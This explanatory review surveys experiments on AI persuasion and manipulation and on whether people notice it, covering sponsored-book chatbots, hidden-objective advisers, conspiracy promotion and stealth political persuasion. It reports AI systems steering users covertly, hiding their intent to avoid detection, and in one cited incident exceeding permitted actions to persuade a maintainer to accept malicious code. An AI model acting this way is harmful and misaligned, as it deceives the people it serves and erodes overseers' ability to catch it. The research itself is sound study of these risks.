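# Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them? Human judgement as a defence against AI persuasion

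## What does it mean to rely on people to catch AI manipulation?

Conversational AI systems now give advice, carry out professional work and ask people for permission to act. In each role they can influence the person they are talking to, and the usual safeguard against bad influence is that person's own judgement. Users can ignore poor advice, experts can check an analysis, and operators can refuse a request. This safeguard works against manipulation only if people can tell when it is happening, or can resist it when they cannot tell.

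In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had regular e-book readers choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles with a chatbot's help. The researchers' software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, and they instructed the chatbot to persuade readers to choose those. Nobody told the readers, and nothing in the set-up blocked the steering, so readers had only their own judgement to protect them. Random choice would have led 20% of readers to a sponsored book. With the chatbot pushing, 61.2% chose one, and 22.3% of readers reported afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Readers may have been less watchful because the stakes were low. In every version of the experiment, most participants preferred a one-dollar bonus to the book they had just picked.

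### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, and can be entirely open and honest. Manipulation means influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement. Deception means causing a false belief. Steering means pushing a person towards a particular option, whether or not anyone discloses it. A hidden objective is a goal the AI pursues that nobody tells the person about.

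Writers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats deception as a kind of manipulation, which is itself a kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as deceiving them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weak points in how people decide.

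The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as necessarily hidden, because some of it happens in plain view. One of Klenk's examples, which comes from Anne Barnhill, is a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she travels to New York. He makes no secret of his aim, yet she feels guilty and cancels. Exposing this kind of manipulation doesn't necessarily end it, so researchers need to measure what people do after they notice manipulation, as well as how often they notice it. To cover open manipulation, the definition above joins trickery and pressure with an "or", but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this leaves open what the two have in common.

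A barrister's closing speech is an honest one-sided argument, and it counts as persuasion because everyone in court knows whose side it serves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested a harder case in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which fifty professional analysts worked through a dataset with an AI coding agent. On each of five judgement calls, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had a lean. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see, and the coding agent's behaviour fits that definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), has a stricter definition, which requires that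 the influence circumvent or degrade the person's capacity to reason. Sound arguments that an analyst can examine probably don't do that. A reasonable way to settle such cases is to ask whether the influence would survive disclosure. If the analysts would have discounted the advice on learning about the coin flip, its influence depended on hiding the lean.

True statements can manipulate people if they are chosen selectively. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate is telling the truth but, on some evidence, makes the patient more likely to agree. The book chatbot mostly worked this way and rarely fabricated anything. Far more often, the models added caveats to the books that had no sponsor or described them flatly, and both tactics were more strongly associated with sponsored choices than any praise was. A reader could believe nothing false about any book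 and still have made a biased comparison. Klenk argues that misleading someone about one's aims is itself deception in a broad sense, which would make every hidden objective deceptive. The narrower sense, a false belief about the matter in hand, is more useful for thinking about safeguards, because fact-checking can catch a false claim about a book but not the omission of a true one.

Whether flattery is manipulative depends on what it is for. A compliment that changes nothing is not even persuasion. In simulations reported in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), an assistant with malicious instructions talked to a simulated user who was considering whether to report misconduct at work. The assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, dwelt on the chance of retaliation, and presented a milder course of action as the safe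 one. The compliment could have been true, but it was manipulative because it affected how much the user trusted the assistant while being irrelevant to whether to file the report.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes the line between them as "hard to sustain in practice". Experimenters avoid this problem by giving the AI a hidden objective and checking whether people move towards it. This gives them a clear test, but it counts some honest arguments as manipulation.

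Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that a person might be expected to catch. The harm of the process is present whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning. The harm of the outcome depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. During a conversation, the person can observe only the process. By the time the outcome is visible, they have usually made the decision, and someone who is content with a bad choice may never re-examine it.

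### Three positions a person can be in

Users who take advice make their own decisions and bear most of the loss if those decisions go badly. The book buyers were in this position, as is anyone who asks a chatbot about a pension or a rash. Users often ask because the system has more information about the options than they do.

A professional reviewing AI work knows more and is accountable to others for the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In the trial with the coin flips, the analysts went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were defensible each time, so the analysts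 were not missing errors, but a coin flip settled most of the analysis while they were nominally in charge. Expertise may protect people elsewhere, or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) may cancel out that protection.

A gatekeeper is someone whose permission the AI needs. An older example is the "AI box" thought experiment, which proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* recounts, in which an isolated superintelligence talks an operator into letting it out. An everyday example is the approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks a person to permit an action before carrying it out. Getting past such a safeguard by manipulating the person rather than attacking the technology is called social engineering. Gatekeepers need to be more reliable than advice-takers because one wrong "yes" can be enough to defeat the safeguard.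 If a gatekeeper has a 99% chance of refusing each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance of refusing a hundred in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

### Detecting is not the same as resisting

Detection is recognising that one is being manipulated. Resistance is not being moved, whether or not one recognised anything. All four combinations occur.

| | Not moved | Moved |
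|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | A shopper spots the sales pitch and picks a different book | A daughter sees the guilt trip for what it is and cancels her holiday anyway |
| **Not detected** | A shopper who already wants a certain novel ignores the chatbot's suggestion and suspects nothing | A shopper takes the sponsored book and reports no bias |

The shopping experiment gives a rough idea of how many people belong in each cell of the bottom row. Of every 100 people the chatbot openly pushed, about 61 chose a sponsored book. Chance accounts for 20 of them, so the chatbot moved the other 41. Only 22 people reported bias, so even if all of them were among the 41, at least 19 were moved without noticing. In another group, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent. There, 59% avoided the sponsored books and about 15% reported bias, so at least 44 in 100 avoided the books without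 reporting bias. Many of those people probably never felt drawn to a sponsored book, so anyone who looked only at their choices would credit them with vigilance they may not have had.

Evidence for the top right cell, people who know and are moved anyway, is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues warned a further group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop from 61.2% that was not statistically significant. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report that a chatbot promoting the strictly worse of two index funds cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the choice. These experiments show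 that disclosure can fail to protect people, but they don't establish that people who fully grasped the manipulation went along with it. People can read that an adviser has an interest without connecting it to the argument in front of them. Even with labels on the screen, most of the book buyers failed to identify which products the chatbot had been promoting.

### Hit rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well someone detects manipulation. The hit rate is the share of real manipulation attempts that the person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the person flags. Someone who can't tell manipulative messages from honest ones can still get a perfect score on either number, by flagging every message (a hit rate of 100%) or flagging none (a false alarm rate of zero).

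Automatic detectors show why missed manipulation and false accusations both need to be measured. The AI models that Pi and colleagues used to judge simulated conversations almost never accused a benign assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 10, and flagging anything above a low threshold, reduced the share missed to 20%. Whether this made the detector better depends on how many benign assistants it also flagged.

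False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If 10 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, a person with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would flag 8 manipulative messages and 99 of the 990 honest ones. More than nine in ten of their alarms would be wrong, and they will reasonably start ignoring them.

The shopping experiment has no true false alarm rate, because every version contained some promotion. The closest substitute is the rate of reported bias in the two groups that saw sponsored titles first but got no sales talk, which the published detection figures imply was roughly 10 to 12%. Compared with that rate, the 22% under open persuasion reflects some ability to notice it, while the figure of about 15% under concealment is only a few points higher.

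### The argument for relying on people

The case for human judgement as a defence has four premises:

1. Manipulation leaves signs that a person in the conversation could see.
2. People notice those signs.
3. People who notice will refuse.
4. Refusal is effective.

Each premise assumes that the one before it holds, so the chance that the defence stops a given attempt is the product of four conditional probabilities. If each were 90%, the defence would work about 66% of the time. It also can't work more often than its least likely step. Among the book buyers, 22% noticed, so even if all of them had refused, the defence would have protected only 22 in 100.

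Salvi and colleagues found many signs of manipulation in chatbot transcripts. For example, the chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books, though the gap fell to 29 words when the researchers told the model to hide its intent. The researchers also knew which books were sponsored, whereas a shopper sees only one conversation and doesn't know. Watching for manipulative tactics may not help much either. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. People who learn to spot flattery and scare tactics may therefore be watching for tactics that aren't what influences them.

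To find out whether people notice manipulation, researchers need to compare a manipulative AI with an honest one, without telling participants what the study is about. They should also report both how often people miss manipulation and how often they suspect it when there is none. Timing matters too, because asking about bias after the task may prompt suspicions that participants didn't have during it, or miss suspicions that faded.

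To test whether people who notice manipulation will resist it, researchers have to tell them about it and see how they respond. The most encouraging result so far comes from Smith and colleagues, who had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named each manipulative tactic as it appeared and explained the incentive behind it. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective. This supports the idea that people resist manipulation once they notice it, but because the interface pointed out the tactics, the result doesn't show how many people would have noticed them on their own.

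How well refusal works depends mostly on the system around the person, including whether the AI can act anyway, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether the conversation continues. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, users accepted the malicious assistant's recommendation in 15% of scenarios when there was no further exchange, and in 36% when the assistant got another turn. Simulated users are a poor stand-in for real ones, so the size of the increase may be different with real people. But whoever builds the system decides whether an agent may ask again or take the same request to a colleague, and no test of one person's judgement measures that.

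## How strongly can AI systems move people?

In text conversations, AI systems now persuade people better than the most skilled humans researchers have matched against them, so it matters whether people notice when an AI is trying to persuade them. Researchers disagree about how far this advantage carries over into ordinary life, and the answer depends a good deal on whether the AI has to bring up the subject itself.

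### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of them at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. They instructed the persuading AI to rely on information because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

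| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policy issues everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. An average could hide a few gifted individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34%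 after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI models in each experiment separately, the gap shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table pools the AI's results across experiments.)

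### The AI at human speed

The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the AI had to keep its replies to roughly 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. In that condition, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

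This suggests that the AI's edge comes from the amount of material it can deliver rather than any special skill at reading people. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could detect no further advantage from being an AI. An earlier AISI study with more than 42,000 people, which Simon summarises, also found that models that gave more facts were more persuasive. In that study, tailoring answers to the individual had little effect.

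It is less clear why volume works. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the effect could come from the weight of extra evidence or from something else, such as a lack of time to think of objections. The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was also not an exact comparison, since the AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7. Still, the finding makes message limits a plausible safeguard. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on spotting manipulation, because thirty-odd ordinary claims could persuade someone without any one of them looking suspicious.

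People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

### Donations, and how long the effect lasts

The fourth experiment tested whether an AI could persuade people to give up money, rather than just change a rating on a scale. People decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. For this experiment, the researchers told the AI to stress what a donation achieves in practice.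 The sums are tiny, and people may be more careful with their own savings than with a bonus they have just received.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions among those who responded had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. This is reassuring about permanent changes in political outlook, but less so about one-off decisions, because people who later stop finding the argument convincing don't get back the money they paid.

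### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Hackenburg's AI was told to inform people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when an AI is told to manipulate them. In their nine studies, Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, investments or dietary supplements with people in the US, the UK and India. One version had a covert goal and was told to use specific manipulative tactics to reach it. Another also had a covert goal, but it was not told which tactics to use and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided flip cards instead of talking to an AI.

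The researchers measured manipulation attempts by using a second AI model to check the first model's responses in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The version with orders to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses. The version with a hidden goal but no such orders did so in 8.8%, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

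Success didn't follow the same pattern. On public policy, both versions were better than the flip cards at strengthening people's existing views and at getting them to agree to sign a petition, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. On investments, both got more people than the cards did to switch their preferred fund and to stake bonus money on their choice, and the orders to manipulate made a difference only among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the AI's position. On supplements, only the version with orders to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

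The AI looks weak on supplements partly because it was compared with unusually persuasive flip cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews. Results in India also differed from those in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country provides little evidence about another.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, yet they were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the person's environment were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. The model may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Even so, developers need to measure how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how often it succeeds.

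### Persuading people of false claims

True positions usually have better evidence behind them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects people, using a sample of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

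A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference well within what chance could produce. The ordinary version, with safeguards, promoted conspiracies about as readily and as effectively (11.9 points up, 12.9 down). Participants didn't seem to sense that anything was wrong. In the experiment without safeguards, they rated the conspiracy-promoting AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer than the debunking AI's, and judged it no more biased.

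The truth did have some advantages. When the AI debunked the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. In another of the experiments, debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. When the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But that correction required someone who knew about the deception to step in straight away, and a user manipulated in private has no one to do this.

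Costello and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The effect of promoting conspiracies dropped to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking them held up at 11.0. Part of the drop came from the model refusing or changing sides in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its former effect. It used far fewer false claims, so it relied mostly on picking suggestive facts and leaving out context.

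The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories, by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. On this evidence, what the developer built into the model protected people far better than their own judgement did. All the participants began undecided, though, and committed sceptics would presumably have been harder to convince.

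### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In each of these experiments, the conversation was about what the AI had been instructed to change. In everyday chatbot use, people choose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 of them entered an eight-week experiment. One group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

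Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If attitudes followed a bell curve, stealth persuasion would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th. When the researchers treated one survey question as a mock ballot, stealth persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

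One reason for the difference is that users in the stealth group received little persuasion. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics story to users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

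The hidden arguments were rare, but that explains only a small part of the gap between their effect and that of the open conversation. Among people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose conversations offered more openings for the arguments didn't move further either. A passing remark in a chat about something else may be a weak form of persuasion.

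The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stealth group, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a user in the stealth group might have last seen an argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14. The users' own behaviour determined who was in this subgroup, so the figure isn't a clean causal estimate, but it suggests that timing explains part of the tenfold gap.

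People in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly higher on "trying to persuade" them, by 0.13 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. After the open conversation, the difference in the persuasion rating was 1.55 standard deviations, so people noticed that the AI was trying to persuade them. It still moved them about ten times as far as people in the stealth group. These are averages, and the most suspicious participants may have been the ones who didn't change their minds, but general awareness of a persuasive aim clearly didn't cancel the effect.

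### Do laboratory effects carry over into ordinary life?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. If every campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon argues that getting people's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating an argument would suggest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't beat professionals outside the lab, but stresses how hard this is to know.

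The sceptics' strongest evidence is the field experiment, because Velez and colleagues designed it to favour the AI. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and altered the platform to create openings for persuasion. Political conversations are even rarer in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude.

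Evidence on the other side of the argument includes behaviour as well as opinions. The Save the Children donations were real money, and the book buyers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored titles made real choices, though the stakes were small. Other evidence comes from outside the laboratory. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It also describes an incident in which an AI model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These cases show that people and AI systems are making such attempts, but not how often they succeed.

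In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) claims that AI influence is within the human range now but could soon go well beyond it. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they acknowledge that a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Their experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on how persuasive such a model could be.

The two sides are partly describing different situations, as a less prominent result from the field experiment shows. During the warm-up weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to half of them. Those users' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with users who got a balanced account, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic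 income on the same platform with a comparable prompt. The main difference was that these users were already discussing the subject the chatbot was promoting.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far on mass political persuasion. An AI trying to swing an election through ordinary chats has to keep finding excuses to mention it. But a user who asks which pension to choose has already raised the subject, and so has an analyst who asks an agent to help with a dataset. When an agent needs an operator's permission, it raises the subject itself as a normal part of the job. In those cases the AI already has the person's attention, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide, though still a rough one. Paid participants may read more patiently than busy people, and they have less at stake. On the other hand, most of them had a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI, whereas a real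 user may consult the same assistant every day.

### Manipulation in Google DeepMind's safety framework

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to harmful manipulation, or related ideas, in published model cards or specifications of how their models should behave. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

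King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the framework now has an "exploratory" critical capability level for harmful manipulation. This level is meant to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company uses the methods from its nine studies to test models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for this risk. King cautions that behaviour in those controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

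The severity threshold could leave out a chatbot that nudges millions of shoppers towards slightly worse products, because it might never severely harm any of them. The focus on misuse also leaves out cases like the incident AISI describes, which is hard to call misuse by a person because the model went beyond what its operators had sanctioned when it tried to win over the maintainer.

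## Do users notice when an AI is steering them?

Most users don't notice that an AI is steering them, at least when nobody has warned them. In two experiments where the steering was secret, fewer than a third of participants said they suspected anything. In an earlier experiment 61% noticed, but those participants knew that the chatbot worked for a seller and could win money for spotting its aim. People who do notice are usually right about what the AI is promoting, so in these experiments missed manipulation was a bigger problem than false suspicion.

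### Five versions of the same bookshop

Salvi and colleagues divided their 2,012 readers among five versions of the bookshop. Two versions promoted sponsored titles only by position, and the other three used a chatbot instructed to persuade.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored titles at the top of each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
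| Neutral chatbot, sponsored titles shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with orders to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference to what readers chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did change their choices, and the effect was about the same for all five AI models in the experiment (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3).

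After choosing a book, readers said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their accuracy score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. A group's average score is therefore the share who reported bias multiplied by how accurate those people were. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias and their answers were 80.1% accurate, which gives an average score of 17.9%. With the concealed version, 14.6% reported bias and their answers were 68.0% accurate.

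Oddly, this score gives full marks to a reader who names one promoted book and misses three others, and none to a reader who correctly senses steering but names the wrong book. The share of readers who reported bias is easier to interpret, and it shows that the scores are low mainly because people didn't notice any steering. Most of those who did notice could say what the chatbot was promoting.

The accuracy of the answers also helps separate real detection from guessing. Among search-engine users who reported bias, 24.4% of the products they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from blind guessing. The figure for the neutral chatbot was 37.6%. If people who were guessing about the persuasive chatbot named sponsored products at that same rate, about 70% of the bias reports about it came from readers who had spotted something. That would be 15 or 16% of all readers in that group,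 and 7 or 8% under concealment. These estimates may be too high, because a guesser would probably name the book the chatbot had talked about most, which was usually sponsored.

### What the labels did and didn't do

The labelled version had the highest detection score. Because the score can't exceed the share of readers who reported bias, at least 35% of that group must have reported it. Up to 65% therefore said they saw no bias, despite a warning and labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but didn't recognise the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion. The chatbot sometimes made this harder to recognise by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some readers may also have thought openly labelled advertising was fair, and so truthfully answered that the system wasn't biased.

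A later step in the experiment favours the first explanation. The researchers explained the experiment, revealed which titles were sponsored, and let readers reconsider whether to keep their book or take the one-dollar bonus. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions. Only about a third had kept it at first, so this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of those readers. The fall was as large in the labelled group as in the other two, so readers apparently learned something from the researchers that they had not learned from the labels. But the researchers also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some people may have been reacting to that rather than to learning whether their book was sponsored.

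### Hiding the steering also weakened it

Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made it harder to detect and much less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection accuracy by 14.3 points. The concealed one raised them by 13.9 and 5.9 points, about 60% less in each case.

The transcripts suggest this was because the models treated the unsponsored books much more fairly when told to be subtle. The openly persuasive chatbot described unsponsored books in a flat, perfunctory way 42 percentage points more often than sponsored ones, but the gap was only 8 points when it concealed its persuasion. The gap in how often it tailored its pitch to the reader's tastes fell from 65 points to 33. When the researchers adjusted for tactics and wording, the difference in persuasion between the open and concealed versions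 shrank from 20.5 points to 1.7. The chatbot seems to have had to give up some of its most effective behaviour to look impartial, although the experiment didn't test which features readers noticed.

Salvi and colleagues consider the concealed version the most worrying, because it still influenced users and they rarely noticed. But the same results also suggest that alert users help, since a seller who fears exposure has to settle for less influence. How much this protects people depends on how much exposure would harm the seller, and the harm would be small if the few users who notice have nobody to tell. The trade-off between influence and concealment may not last either, because these were general-purpose models instructed to be subtle, and a company could train a model to be both persuasive and hard to detect.

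### Advisers paid in points for bad advice

The book buyers may have enjoyed the sponsored titles just as much, so it's hard to say whether they lost anything. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead used decisions with one good option and three bad ones. Its 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. Some got financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to buy, and others got emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. The bad purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription, and the bad ways of coping included avoidance and self-blame.

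Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden objective. Its instructions awarded 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective and a set of established psychological tactics. The advisers also had a personality profile of the user.

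The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in September 2026. In that version, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two misaligned advisers raised the odds that someone would prefer a bad option by a factor of roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. (The preprint is a less reliable guide to the financial shifts, because its abstract and its results section give different figures for them.)

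The researchers didn't ask participants whether the adviser had ulterior motives, but some raised the possibility in their feedback. The preprint breaks these comments down by group. The helpfulness ratings here come from the PNAS version.

| Adviser | Called it helpful: financial | Called it helpful: emotional | Volunteered a suspicion: financial | Volunteered a suspicion: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
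| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective plus tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

More than three-quarters of people in every group called their adviser helpful. The misaligned advisers got somewhat lower ratings, but each participant met only one adviser, so could not compare. A company that saw a 79% or 87% approval rate would have no reason to suspect that its product was steering users towards bad purchases. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI that misled people even got higher ratings.

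The tactics did not reliably increase the adviser's influence, yet more people became suspicious of it, so they seem to have done the manipulator more harm than good. The groups had only about 38 people each, so the financial figures of 13.2% and 28.9% represent 5 and 11 people, and the difference could be due to chance. The difference does fit the bookshop result, in which people also noticed the heavier sales pitch more easily.

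Participants were less often suspicious in the emotional scenarios, where the differences between advisers could easily be due to chance. Sabour and colleagues take this to mean that the influence was more covert. Another possibility is that people recognise a sales pitch but don't know to be suspicious of an adviser that encourages them to blame themselves.

### Noticing a brand without noticing an advert

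Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe a study of a more familiar hidden objective, advertising. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter. Some had an ordinary chatbot, while others had one that worked product recommendations into its answers, either without disclosure or with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the response. Participants believed that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

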